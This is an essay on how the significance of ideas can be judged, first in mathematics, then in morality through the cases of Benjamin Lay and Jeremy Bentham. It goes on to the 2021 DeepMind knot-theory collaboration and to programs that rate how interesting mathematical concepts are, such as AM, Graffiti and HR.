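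*Realizing Infinity* (2023) suggests a stricter test, which counts a definition as "actually useful" only if it is an integral part of a proof of a theorem that doesn't mention it. Cantor's ω passes because it is integral to a proof of Goodstein's theorem, which is only about whole numbers. The test rules out justifying a definition by theorems about itself, but it is still too easy to pass, because the other theorem might be one that nobody had reason to want.

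Later use better supports a judgment that an idea is significant if the idea solves a problem posed before it existed. People had wanted a formula for equations of the fifth degree long before Galois defined his groups, so they couldn't have chosen the problem to make groups look good. Taste still affects which old problems people remember, and Hilbert's list of problems shows how much one person's choices can matter. But whether an idea solves a given problem doesn't depend on how much people admire the idea.

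Shor considered links between fields that developed separately almost the only sure sign of worthwhile research, but they are harder to judge. The school of reversible numbers would have better evidence if topologists, who had never cared about reversals, began to need its theorems. Mathematicians may go looking for links with a fashionable subject, though, so a link is the strongest evidence when it solves a problem that people in the other field already had.

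Uses in science depend least on mathematicians' taste, because electrons behave the same way whatever mathematicians admire. But scientists tend to try the mathematics they already know, and a neglected theory might have worked as well. Usefulness is also a poor measure of depth. Tables of logarithms were extremely useful to astronomers and navigators, but nobody thinks they are deep. Many theorems that mathematicians call deep have no known use in science.

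So the objection is partly right. Mathematicians use their taste to decide which problems and connections matter, but their taste has no effect on whether an idea solves those problems or makes those connections. Someone who finds Goodstein's sequences boring can accept his proof and still think ω wasn't worth inventing. They would have to admit, though, that infinite numbers can help prove something about finite ones.

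## Can a moral judgment be vindicated in a similar way?

Some moral judgments have also begun as one person's complaint and ended as common sense. In 1738 Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who had seen slavery as a shopkeeper in Barbados, went to his church's yearly meeting in New Jersey with a sword and a hollow book with a bladder of red juice hidden inside. He told the slave owners there that God would shed the blood of people who enslaved others, then stabbed the book and spattered them. He also published a long attack on slave owners that year, and the Quakers disowned him. In 1758 the yearly meeting stopped letting members who bought or sold slaves take part in church business. In 1776 it decided to disown any who still kept slaves, and today no country lets one person legally own another.

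The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham dissented on two other subjects. In a book published in 1789, he wrote that the question to ask about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Around 1785 he had also written, but didn't publish, an essay against punishing sex between men, for which England then hanged people.

Bentham's views have prevailed less completely than Lay's. England stopped treating all sex between men as a crime in 1967, but more than sixty countries still punish it. Many countries now have laws against cruelty to animals, yet people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. (Bentham had no objection to eating animals if they died quickly. He objected to tormenting them.)

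Later agreement can't make a moral judgment right. If it did, Lay would have been wrong about slavery in 1738 and become right after his death, and Bentham would now be right about homosexuality in England and wrong about it in Uganda. Mathematicians can point to what an idea later led to, such as the solution of an old problem. For a moral judgment, the counterpart might be how well it fits other judgments, how many of them it unifies, what problems it solves, or whether separate societies arrive at it.

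### Fit with considered judgments

John Rawls used the name "reflective equilibrium" for a way of testing moral views against one another. People start with their considered judgments, the ones they make calmly and feel sure of, and look for principles that would account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, they revise whichever seems less secure, and continue until the principles and judgments agree.

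Lay's view did well on this test, even by his opponents' standards. Quakers refused to fight in wars, yet slave traders got many of their captives from wars. Quakers also accepted the golden rule. In 1688 four men at Germantown, near Philadelphia, had already asked fellow Quakers how they would like to be slaves. A Quaker slave owner had to explain why these principles did not apply to Africans.

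A moral view fails the test if it conflicts with judgments that people can't give up even after careful thought, and they can't remove the conflict without unacceptable sacrifices. But people decide for themselves which sacrifices are acceptable. Kummer had to change his assumptions when 47 did not factor as he hoped, whereas Quakers could have restored consistency by dropping their objection to war.

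McGrath (2023), summarising her book *Moral Knowledge*, argues that reflective equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral knowledge. Ordinary people know that slavery is wrong without such systematic reflection, and someone can apply the method perfectly to bad starting points. Phillips (2020), in a review also titled *Moral Knowledge*, describes her example of a person whose considered judgments include a duty to kill at random now and then. Careful reasoning might only make this person's views more consistent. Real defenders of slavery raise the same worry. According to Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, the philosopher David Killoren thinks they could probably have made their views logically consistent.

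Phillips accepts that individuals don't need the method but thinks it may still describe how a whole society should reach its moral views. It then matters whose judgments are included. Sherman notes that enslaved people were often the majority where slavery existed, and that most of the opinions that survive from the past are those of the powerful. A society that had counted everyone's considered judgments might never have found slavery acceptable, but a slave owner would have denied that everyone's judgments should count.

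### One principle for many judgments

Bentham's question about suffering connects judgments that people had made separately. He thought that if skin colour is no reason to leave a person to a tormentor, the number of legs is no reason to leave an animal to one. The same concern led him to ask whom sex between men harms. Some writers said it would reduce the population. Bentham answered that if this justified burning such men alive, monks, who also have no children, should be roasted over a slow fire.

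This is something like fruitfulness, since a principle that seems right about slaves also gives answers about animals and sex that few people of the time expected. The fruitfulness would be a sham if the principle were only a list. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, invents such a list called "schliberalism", the theory that fetuses have rights, pleasure is good and people may break promises. Like Tappenden's unified theory of milkshakes and Saturn, it gives one name to unrelated things.

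A genuinely unifying principle can still fail because it implies something unacceptable, but philosophers disagree about when this has happened. If the total amount of happiness is all that matters, an enormous population of slightly happy people may be better than a small population of very happy ones. Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject the principle. Philosophical Multicore's *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026) instead accepts the conclusion and attributes its apparent wrongness to our poor intuition for large numbers. It also concedes that we have no theory of what makes an argument for a moral position good.

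Unification also doesn't particularly favour Lay's or Bentham's views. Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that reason should rule appetite, humans animals, men women, and masters the people he considered slaves by nature. The single idea that the better should rule the worse covers all four cases at least as neatly as Bentham's idea covers his.

### Problems people already had

Philip Kitcher, whose theory of explanation also relied on unification, thinks of morality as a kind of technology. In *The Ethical Project* (2011) he argues that early humans cared about each other enough to live in groups but not enough to get along easily, and developed moral rules to deal with the resulting conflicts. He counts a moral change as progress if it solves such problems. On this view morality can improve without approaching an ideal, just as engineers can improve the bicycle without approaching a perfect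 one.

On Kitcher's account, a reform fails if the people it was meant to help have the same complaints afterwards, or if it causes worse ones. Prohibition is a clear example. The United States banned alcohol in 1920, partly to reduce drunkenness and poverty, and repealed the ban in 1933 after years of smuggling and gang violence.

Kitcher's account also gives moral judgments something like the best evidence in mathematics, which is that an idea solves a problem that existed before it. Enslaved people in New York rebelled in 1712, long before Lay wrote anything, so he didn't invent their grievance to make his view look good. But slave owners also had a problem, how to prevent rebellions, and they dealt with it through patrols and harsher laws. Kitcher needs a reason to count the first problem and dismiss the second. He proposes to settle such questions by imagining a conversation in which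 everyone affected takes part, nobody relies on factual mistakes, and everyone looks for a solution the others could live with. The participants would reject the slave owners' solution, but mainly because enslaved people would have an equal say. Animals couldn't take part, so someone would first have to decide that they deserve a representative.

### Societies moving the same way

Huemer argues that history supports one moral outlook, liberalism, by which he means treating people as moral equals, respecting individuals and opposing needless violence. Governments that once routinely tortured suspects have mostly outlawed the practice. Women began to get the vote in large numbers around 1920. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but Huemer counts about half of all countries as democracies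 now.

He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if slavery had become unprofitable just as unrelated causes made war less glorious and women's suffrage more popular. He argues instead that liberalism is correct and people are slowly discovering this. In every generation, some people are a little less biased than the rest, and they shift opinion slightly. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions, but not atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's view, it was easier for someone else to go further.

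Huemer argues that abolition was likely because moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, slavery is seriously unjust, and people tend to abolish what they consider seriously unjust. He doesn't claim that injustice itself causes anything. His critics mostly dispute that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate. He supports that claim by comparing morality with mathematics, where we also know facts that don't cause our beliefs. But McGrath, as Phillips reports, objects that the facts differ in how obvious they are. Hardly anyone who understood "1 + 1 = 2" has ever thought it false, whereas "slavery is unjust" would have seemed obviously false to countless people who understood it. Phillips thinks it would be fairer to compare "1 + 1 = 2" with the claim that causing pain is a reason against an action. Few people have ever denied that claim, though a slave owner could accept it and say that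 other reasons outweighed it.

A lasting, worldwide return to slavery or wars of conquest would count against Huemer, as would convergence on some illiberal value. It is hard to say how long such a return would have to last, because he allows progress to take centuries. Democracy has lost ground in many countries since he wrote, but he could call this a pause. Overcoming Bias' *Testing Moral Progress* questions whether moral opinions have converged at all. They may vary as much now as they did thousands of years ago, even if the average has moved.

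### Interest, wealth and power

A debunking explanation accounts for a belief without assuming that it is true. In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Cofnas (2019) offers one for the spread of liberalism. Most people dislike being bullied, so they push for equal treatment when they have the chance. Cofnas thinks that hunter-gatherers did this when they overthrew their dominant males, and that farming later allowed rulers with armies to restore hierarchy. On this account, the modern trend is partly a return to hunter-gatherer equality. Women and colonised peoples won better treatment largely by demanding it, and nobody had to perceive a moral truth for their demands to succeed.

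Animals are a difficulty for this explanation because many people have come to care about them even though they can't demand anything. Cofnas answers that life becomes less violent as societies grow richer and safer, which leaves people more sensitive to suffering. He adds that natural selection gave us empathy because it helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it revealed moral facts. Natural selection presumably also gave us our ability to count, but that ability was useful partly because the arithmetic is true. An ancestor who saw three lions enter a thicket and two come out was safer for concluding that one was still there. Debunkers say that moral truth plays no similar part in explaining why our moral beliefs were useful.

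Wealth may explain a good deal without empathy. Huemer objects that aristocrats were rich and secure but seldom liberal. This objection is weaker than it looks. Overcoming Bias points out that a rich society can differ from a poor one in ways that rich people don't differ from their poorer neighbours. For example, people in rich societies have far fewer children than people in poor ones, even where rich and poor people in the same society have about the same number.

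Historians have argued for decades about whether Britain gave up slavery for economic reasons. Eric Williams claimed in 1944 that it did so once its Caribbean colonies were in decline. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave economy was still profitable and growing when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants takes a middle view. He thinks the arguments against slavery were old but persuaded enough people only when wage labour offered a workable alternative. If he is right, economic change explains why people finally listened to arguments like Lay's. It doesn't show that the arguments were bad, just as the demand from computing that raised the status of graph theory didn't make its theorems less true.

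Power is more troubling, because it can spread bad values as easily as good ones. Britain introduced laws against sex between men in many of its colonies, starting with India's penal code of 1860. France had dropped its ban in 1791, and countries that copied French law often did the same. Someone looking only at the British Empire in 1900 would have seen very different societies converging on the view that Bentham rejected. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues more generally that agreement can have causes unrelated to reasoning, so a realist has to show separately that it came about for the right reasons.

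### Three readings of the same history

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. On their view, slavery was wrong in 1738 in the same way that Fermat's Last Theorem was true then, and Lay noticed it before most of his neighbours did.

Constructivists think moral claims are true because they follow from people's own practical commitments. If this means each person's particular commitments, a slave owner whose commitments were harsh enough may have made no mistake. Christine Korsgaard avoids this result by arguing that some commitments come with being an agent at all, including a commitment to Kant's categorical imperative, which says roughly that we should act only on principles we could will everyone to follow. On her view, Lay was pointing out to slave owners that they were breaking a rule that already bound them.

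Anti-realists deny that there was any such fact to notice, but they can still say that slave owners believed falsehoods about race and applied their principles inconsistently. Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar think that demands for consistency have driven a lot of moral change. Someone who hates dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat, for example, may give up the meat when a friend asks what the difference is. Anti-realists can also still talk about moral progress. *Moral Teleology* defends a theory of moral progress through cultural evolution and argues that realism can't account for such progress.

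Cofnas thinks that realism and anti-realism make largely the same predictions about whether societies will converge, so convergence alone favours neither. This seems right, and it probably applies to Korsgaard's view too. History is more useful for finding out why people held a particular belief. If they gave it up when they learned new facts or met the people it harmed, we have a reason to distrust the old belief on any of these views.

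### Who can check a moral expert?

Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 different days. If it rains on about 70 of them, even people who dislike her methods have to admit she is good at this. She can also use the results to correct herself. McGrath, as quoted by Sherman, argues that moral judgment has no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy". To find out whether Lay had good moral judgment, we compare his opinions with our own, so the people we consider wise tend to be those who agree with us. Cholbi argues that even the conditions for being a moral expert depend on which moral theory is true. A utilitarian might want someone good at predicting what will make people happy, and a Kantian might not care much about that.

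McGrath concludes that our beliefs on hotly disputed moral questions don't amount to knowledge, because we have no more reason to think the other side is mistaken than to think we are. Her *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) raises a second puzzle. We happily take a geographer's word for where a city is, but find it odd to decide that eating meat is fine because an expert said so. If there were unobvious moral facts, we might expect to defer to experts about those too. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* replies that moral deference seems odd because we usually regard the other person as no better placed to judge than we are. This would explain our reluctance without denying that there are moral facts, but it doesn't give us a way to check our moral judgments.

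The best reply to McGrath is that we can sometimes spot bad judgment without knowing the right answer. Slave traders had a lot of money at stake, and we know from other subjects that money distorts people's opinions. McGrath accepts that abolitionists could discount their opponents for this reason. Sherman extends the point to people who refuse to consider that they might be wrong, and so keep any mistakes they have, and to the general human reluctance to give up old views. He thinks most people would recognise these as faults, at least in others. This kind of check can lower our trust in one side without showing that the other is right, and it may not help much when both sides are sincere, informed and disinterested.

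We could also look at how people fare after taking someone's moral advice. If their friendships recover and they regret less, the adviser may well have been right. But a planter who took Lay's advice would have lost a fortune, so this test can count against good advice when it is hardest to take.

McGrath thinks that living among other people helps calibrate moral judgment, because we can compare our opinions with theirs. Lay's case shows the limits of this, since his neighbours were mostly decent people who saw nothing wrong with slavery, and their feedback would have trained him out of the judgment we now admire. McGrath recognises the danger, noting that when otherwise upright people do something wrong, they give others misleading evidence that it is acceptable.

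### Lay and Bentham by the mathematical standard

All three judgments meet the requirement of being written down beforehand. Bentham's essay on homosexuality also comes close to meeting the requirement that a judgment not cause its own later success. It didn't appear in print until 1978, eleven years after the law changed in England, so it can't have persuaded the legislators. But his other writings influenced John Stuart Mill, whose principle that the law should interfere only to prevent harm to others was important in the debate. Lay's judgment is further from meeting this requirement, because Quakers he had shamed and inspired later helped lead the movement against slavery.

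Some of Bentham's claims were factual and could have been refuted, such as his claim that tolerance would not empty the country of children. His moral claim, that we shouldn't punish what harms nobody, could not have been refuted in the same way, and neither could Lay's claim that slavery was wrong. If every country had kept slavery, we would conclude that people had failed to listen to Lay, not that he had been mistaken.

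Nobody knows how often moral dissenters turn out to be right, either. Lay and Bentham are famous because we agree with them. Lay also campaigned against drinking tea, but had much less success. In the early twentieth century many reformers were just as sure that eugenics was a moral advance, and more than thirty American states passed laws allowing compulsory sterilisation. Sherman suggests waiting a few generations before trusting a new moral idea, because so many have been fads. But even with a complete list of past dissenters, we would have to use our own moral views to decide which of them were right before we could work out a success rate.

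The greatest difference from mathematics is what an opponent has to concede. A mathematician bored by Goodstein's theorem still has to accept the proof. A slave owner who learned everything we now know would have to give up his beliefs about race and his predictions of disaster after abolition, and would probably have very few arguments left. But if he said he understood how much other people suffered and didn't think it mattered, no later event would force him to take it back.

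## What did the 2021 knot theory collaboration show?

Mathematicians have used computers to look for patterns since the 1960s, when such calculations led to the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the most famous in number theory. In 2021 the AI company DeepMind and mathematicians at Oxford and Sydney did this with neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples to predict an answer. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, reported a theorem about knots and a new approach to an old conjecture about permutations. AI systems have since done much more on their own, but the project is still useful for studying mathematical taste because the paper records fairly clearly what the network contributed and what the mathematicians decided.

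### Two ways to measure a knot

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends glued together. Two knots count as the same if you can turn one into the other by bending and stretching the string without cutting it or passing it through itself. This is hard to judge by eye, so mathematicians calculate invariants, which are properties that stay the same however you bend or stretch the string this way. If an invariant has different values for two knots, the knots are different.

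One of these invariants, the signature, comes from algebra. Every knot is the edge of some two-sided surface, and the way loops on that surface link with one another can be recorded in an expression like the ones Gordan studied. For the trefoil, the simplest knot, one such expression is −2x² + 2xy − 2y², which equals −2(x − y/2)² − (3/2)y². The signature is the number of squares with positive coefficients minus the number with negative coefficients, so the trefoil's signature is −2. For the figure-eight knot, the expression 2x² − 2xy − 2y² equals 2(x − y/2)² − (5/2)y², which has one square of each kind, so the signature is 0. A knot's signature is always an even number.

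Other invariants come from geometry. Thurston showed that the space around most knots has a natural "hyperbolic" geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. The exceptions are knots that fit on the surface of a doughnut, such as the trefoil, and knots made by tying one knot along another. Each hyperbolic knot has only one such geometry, so anything we can measure in it is an invariant. One example is the volume of the space around the knot, which is about 2.03 for the figure-eight knot.

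In this geometry the knot is infinitely far away, and the space near it forms an ever-narrower tube called a cusp. The tube's surface is flat in the way a rolled-up sheet of paper is, so we can cut it open and lay it out as a parallelogram. One side is the meridian, a loop once around the string, and the other is the longitude, a loop along the whole length of the string. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) draws the longitude as a horizontal line of length λ and describes the meridian by a complex number μ, whose real part is how far it leans sideways and whose imaginary part is its height. λ and μ are called the longitudinal and meridional translations, and together they give the shape of the cusp.

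Before this project, mathematicians knew the signature mainly for its connections with four-dimensional spaces. Nobody knew that it was related to hyperbolic geometry.

### From a prediction to a theorem

The mathematicians suspected that the geometric invariants were related to the algebraic ones in a way nobody had noticed. They chose to predict the signature because it was well understood, easy to calculate even for large knots, and a whole number. Their data included about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random ones drawn with 80 crossings. They trained a network to predict the signature of randomly sampled knots from about a dozen geometric measurements.

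On knots outside its training data, the network was right 78% of the time, compared with a baseline of 25%. Its errors were always 2, the smallest possible. So there was probably a relationship, but the network's success did not reveal a formula for it.

The researchers therefore used attribution, a family of techniques for finding out which inputs a network's predictions depend on. Theirs, gradient saliency, measures how quickly the network's error changes when one input changes very slightly, and averages this over all the knots. The score for input i is

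rᵢ = (1/N) Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|,

where N is the number of knots, L is the error on each one and xᵢ is the input. Three inputs scored highest: λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ.

A high score shows only that this network relies on an input. A different network might rely on another input that carries the same information. The researchers had better evidence when they trained a second network on just these three measurements and it did about as well as the first.

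The mathematicians still had to find out how the three measurements fitted together. They plotted the signature against the real part of μ, coloured the points by λ, and eventually defined a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ)/|μ|².

If you start on the meridian and walk along the tube at right angles to it, then when you meet the meridian again you have travelled one longitude minus some number of meridians. That number is the slope, and it is 0 if the parallelogram is a rectangle. For the stevedore knot, λ is 3.9279 and μ is 0.7237 + 1.0160i, so the slope is about 1.83.

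The slope is usually close to twice the signature. The stevedore knot's signature is 0. Another knot, with 12 crossings, has a slope of about −18.6 and a signature of −8, so twice its signature is −16. A linear model that used only the slope predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, so the slope alone captured what the network had found in a dozen measurements.

The mathematicians first conjectured that the gap between the two quantities is at most a linear function of the knot's volume. In symbols, there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that every hyperbolic knot K satisfies

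|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂,

where σ is the signature. Several large datasets supported this, but it is false. The mathematicians found counterexamples among about 36,000 knots that they made from repeatedly twisted braids.

We can see what goes wrong by passing three strands of a knot through a ring, all in the same direction, and giving them q full twists. In suitable cases, the slope changes by about −9q and the signature by about −4q. Twice the signature therefore changes by only −8q, and the gap grows by about q. But the volume can't rise above a fixed limit however many twists we add, so for any c₁ and c₂, enough twists will break the inequality. (With two strands, the slope changes by about −4q and the signature by −2q, so the gap doesn't grow.)

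Heavily twisted knots like these are unusual, so a network could predict the signatures of random knots very well without giving any sign that the conjecture was false. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that what a network learns holds only for the kind of examples it was trained on.

They then proved a weaker result. There is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K)/inj(K)³.

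Here inj(K) is the injectivity radius, roughly the largest radius for which a ball around any point outside the cusp doesn't wrap around the space and overlap itself. Heavy twisting creates a very short loop in the space, which makes this radius small and the right-hand side large, so the twisted knots are no longer counterexamples. To fit the data, c has to be at least 0.234, and the researchers think 0.3 may be enough.

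The mathematicians found the proof themselves. They constructed a fairly simple surface with the knot as its edge, then used an older theorem by Cameron Gordon and Richard Litherland to calculate the signature from that surface. They also proved a version that corrects the slope for certain short loops instead of using the injectivity radius.

The theorem has uses elsewhere in topology. Mathematicians often make new spaces by removing a tube around a knot and gluing it back differently. The ways to do this correspond to fractions, and the new space is hyperbolic for all but a few of them. For the well-known (−2, 3, 7) pretzel knot, the exceptions are 16, 17, 18, 18½, 19 and 20, apart from putting the tube back as it was. The knot's signature is −8 and its slope is about −18.2, so with the signs changed, both the slope and twice the signature fall in the range from 16 to 20. Davies and colleagues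 think nobody had noticed this pattern before. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) calls the theorem perhaps the most impressive result so far from applying machine learning to knots.

### Polynomials and permutations

The project's other result was about permutations, which are ways of ordering a list. Starting from 1234, we can keep swapping pairs of numbers so that a larger one moves ahead of a smaller one. All the permutations we can pass through between a given start and finish, and the swaps that connect them, form a graph called a Bruhat interval. The start and finish also determine a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which is important in the study of symmetry. For 1234 and 3412, the polynomial is 1 + q.

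In the 1980s George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently proposed the combinatorial invariance conjecture, that the shape of the graph determines the polynomial even with all the labels removed. The graphs are hard to get a feeling for, because even permutations of nine numbers can give one with 362,880 points.

The researchers trained a network on unlabelled graphs from a collection of about 24,000. The network predicted the polynomials' coefficients with 63% to 98% accuracy, depending on the coefficient. When the mathematicians gave it only a part of each graph that earlier work suggested might be enough, accuracy rose to between 95.6% and 99%.

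Using attribution, they then found to their surprise that the predictions depended unusually often on swaps involving the smallest or largest number in the list, although the network had no labels to identify these swaps. This led the mathematicians to split each graph into a hypercube (a cube in any number of dimensions) and a graph for a shorter list. They proved that a formula gives the right polynomial for one such splitting, but they didn't know how to find that splitting without the labels. They conjectured that the formula works for every splitting of this kind, which would prove combinatorial invariance if true. They checked the conjecture on about three million intervals.

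Other mathematicians took up the idea. Barkley and Gaetz (2024), in *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals*, proved connections between the hypercube conjecture and several other proposed formulas. In October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model proved the combinatorial invariance conjecture. That proof doesn't by itself show that every hypercube splitting works. Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026), in *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, point out that a stronger version of combinatorial invariance is also still open.

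The proof also led some specialists to say what else they valued in their work. Caselli and Marietti had already drafted *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (2026), whose main motivation was the conjecture. They published the paper anyway because they thought their approach was interesting in its own right. Gowers felt much the same about his problem on groups of acquaintances.

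### Who judged what

The table lists the main choices that required mathematical taste in the project's two parts, and the measurements that informed them.

| Choice | Knots | Permutations |
|---|---|---|
| What to investigate | People: a possible link between geometry and algebra | People: a conjecture from the 1980s |
| What to give the network | People: about a dozen invariants | People, who compared the network's accuracy on different versions of the graph |
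| Whether a pattern is likely | People, from the network's accuracy | People, from the network's accuracy |
| Which features to examine | Machine: attribution picked out three measurements | Machine: attribution picked out certain swaps |
| What concept to define | People: the natural slope | People: the hypercube splitting |
| What to conjecture | People | People |
| Where to look for counterexamples | People: twisted braids | People: all intervals up to a certain size, checked by computer |
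| Whether the result matters | People | People |

The network's main contribution was to rank features by how much they affected its predictions. This ranking is a proxy for how much a feature deserves a mathematician's attention, and it worked well in both cases. But the network had no measure of how interesting anything was, as some earlier programs for finding conjectures did. It would have been trained in the same way to predict something uninteresting, such as the last digit of each knot's volume.

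Davies and colleagues describe the mathematician's role in similar terms. They wanted people to choose conjectures that "not just fit the data but also seem interesting, plausibly true" and, if possible, suggest how to prove them. The first knot conjecture met the first two conditions, and presumably the third, before it turned out to be false.

The results do well by some of the standards that mathematicians have proposed. The knot theorem connects two fields that had seemed unrelated, as Poincaré and Shor recommended. But the mathematicians were looking for such a connection before they trained the network, so the theorem's value is evidence of their taste. The swaps involving the smallest and largest numbers are the best reason to give the machine some credit, since Davies and colleagues found it far from obvious why those swaps should stand out. A person still had to recognise that the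 pattern was worth explaining.

### Did the network guide anyone's intuition?

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that the collaboration's paper overstated the network's role and that much of the press coverage overstated it wildly. He divided the knot project into eleven steps and found that machine learning mattered in only two: showing that the signature was predictable, and reducing the inputs to three. He thought conventional statistics would probably have done this too, since there were only a dozen inputs, the relationship was simple, and there were nearly three million examples.

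This seems plausible. Davies and colleagues themselves describe their attribution method as broadly similar to sensitivity analysis in classical statistics. A simple linear regression on the three measurements might have missed the pattern, because the slope isn't a linear function of them. But Davis also mentions support vector machines, an older method that can detect curved relationships.

Davis did not make this objection to the work on permutations, where the inputs were enormous graphs and the relationship was complicated. He accepted that the mathematicians had learned something unexpected from attribution. But he pointed out that they needed deep knowledge of the problem at almost every stage, including when designing the network. He also wanted to know how many versions of the graph they had tried, because this would show how much work the network had saved them.

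Davis's other main objection was to the claim that the network guided human intuition. He considers a concept intuitive when it makes sense without explicit calculation, perhaps because people can relate it to something familiar like space or motion. He wrote that no teacher would try to give students an intuitive understanding by telling them that a pattern holds in some percentage of a million examples and depends mostly on features A, B and C. In his view, the network mainly helped mathematicians discard some conjectures and pick out others that deserved study.

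Intuition can also mean a trained hunch, which is closer to what the collaborators had in mind. Geordie Williamson, the Sydney mathematician who worked on the permutations, compared it in The Conversation's *Mathematical discoveries take intuition and creativity* to a chess grandmaster's sense that an opponent is in trouble. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) argues that deep learning is most useful for the intuitive parts of mathematics, such as spotting patterns and deciding where counterexamples might be. This is not a reply to Davis, but it suggests that part of the disagreement is about the word "intuition". The network helped the mathematicians form better hunches, but they gained their understanding by defining the slope and working out why twisted knots were different.

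Davis's criticism of the publicity is better supported. DeepMind (2021) announced that the work demonstrated "for the first time that AI can help at the forefront of pure mathematics", although the *Nature* paper credits an earlier program with useful research conjectures. The University of Oxford's *Machine learning helps mathematicians make new connections* refers to a conjecture "suggested by the AI", but the mathematicians had formulated it. Davis noted that everyone involved had a reason to exaggerate, because the results were famous for the AI and not for the mathematics. He also said he knew little about knots and could not judge how important the theorem was.

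A later experiment gives some support for examining a network's internal activity as well as its predictions. In *PatternMiner*, Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents the same predictions from a small network trained on a problem about permutations. One agent also saw how the predictions changed when the researchers altered part of the network's internal activity. Each agent then wrote a rule for solving the problem. The rule based on predictions alone worked for 174 of 249 new pairs of examples, and the rule from the agent with the extra information worked for 214. This is only one comparison, and it used a different technique from gradient saliency.

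In the same project, researchers gave an AI agent most of the jobs people had done in 2021. They chose five broad problems from a well-known survey by the mathematician Richard Stanley. The agent decided what to predict, trained and interpreted the networks, formed conjectures, looked for counterexamples and tried to write proofs. It obtained new results on four of the problems, although OpenAI's proof soon superseded one of them, a partial result on combinatorial invariance. On another problem, the agent kept looking for examples that a certain test could detect only with five dimensions, then six, then seven. The researchers had to tell it to look for a general construction instead, which led to a theorem that no fixed number of dimensions is always enough.

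## Can a machine learn which mathematics is interesting?

In the knot theory project, people decided which patterns were worth pursuing. Programmers have tried since the 1970s to get computers to make that choice, because a computer can produce true statements far faster than anyone can read them. Most of those statements are dull, such as 7 + 5 = 5 + 7, so a program that explores mathematics needs some measure of what is interesting.

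### Hand-written rules

Douglas Lenat's AM, short for Automated Mathematician, started with about 250 rules of thumb and some simple ideas about sets. It kept a list of small tasks, with reasons for doing each one, and worked on the most promising first. For example, it might try to generalise the idea of a prime because primes had turned out to be useful. It rated a concept more highly if it was linked to other highly rated concepts, and it also considered how many examples the concept had. According to Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts in an hour, including the natural numbers, and arrived at the statement that whole numbers factor uniquely into primes. But it eventually stopped producing good ideas. In a later paper, *EURISKO*, Lenat attributed this to AM's inability to discover new rules of thumb. The rules he had written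 for sets were not much help in the subjects AM later reached.

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, looked for inequalities that held for every graph in its collection. One of its conjectures was that the average number of steps between two points of a connected graph is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. Fan Chung proved this in 1988. Early versions produced too many conjectures, which *Artificial intelligence and machine learning generated conjectures with TxGraffiti* (2024) calls a "Sorcerer's Apprentice Problem". Fajtlowicz therefore made Graffiti discard any conjecture that followed from earlier ones. The conjectures it kept led to many papers in graph theory and chemistry, according to *Automated conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (2024).

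Simon Colton began the program HR, named after Hardy and Ramanujan, as a doctoral student in the late 1990s. Toby Walsh, who helped supervise him, recalls in *Adventures in Mathematical Reasoning* (2020) that he advised Colton to avoid number theory because people had studied it for thousands of years. Colton ignored the advice, and HR made several discoveries in number theory.

HR builds new concepts from old ones in small steps. Starting from "a divides b", it can count the divisors of b, then test whether that count also divides b. For example, 9 has three divisors (1, 3 and 9), and 3 divides 9. Colton called such numbers refactorable, though it turned out that other mathematicians had already defined them. HR also conjectured that every odd refactorable number is a square. The proof is short. An odd number has only odd divisors, so an odd refactorable number must have an odd number of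 divisors. Only squares do, because the divisors of any other number come in pairs.

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for five of the measures HR used to score concepts. "Applicability" is the proportion of known cases that are examples of the concept. Sixteen of the numbers from 1 to 100 are refactorable, so their applicability is 0.16. "Comprehensibility" is 1 divided by the number of steps needed to build the concept. The other measures favour concepts that have few inputs, that HR has often built on, or whose examples differ from those of other concepts. All of these are proxies for interestingness, and a dull concept can score well on them. Multiples of 7, for example, are easy to define and fairly common.

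### Interest as compression

Bengio and Malkin (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, propose one principle in place of many rules. The goal is a small library of theorems from which many other provable statements follow in a few steps. A new theorem is useful if adding it makes the library a better summary of everything that can be proved. This is close to Poincaré's idea that a result matters because of the thought it saves.

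Suppose a theorem takes 20 symbols to state and 300 to prove, and ten later proofs depend on it. Without the theorem, those proofs would each repeat the argument, using 3,000 symbols in total. Stating and proving the theorem once takes 320 symbols, which saves 2,680. If only one proof used the theorem, stating it separately would add 20 symbols and save nothing. The size of the library has to count, because otherwise one could join a thousand theorems with the word "and" and call the result a single, extraordinarily useful theorem.

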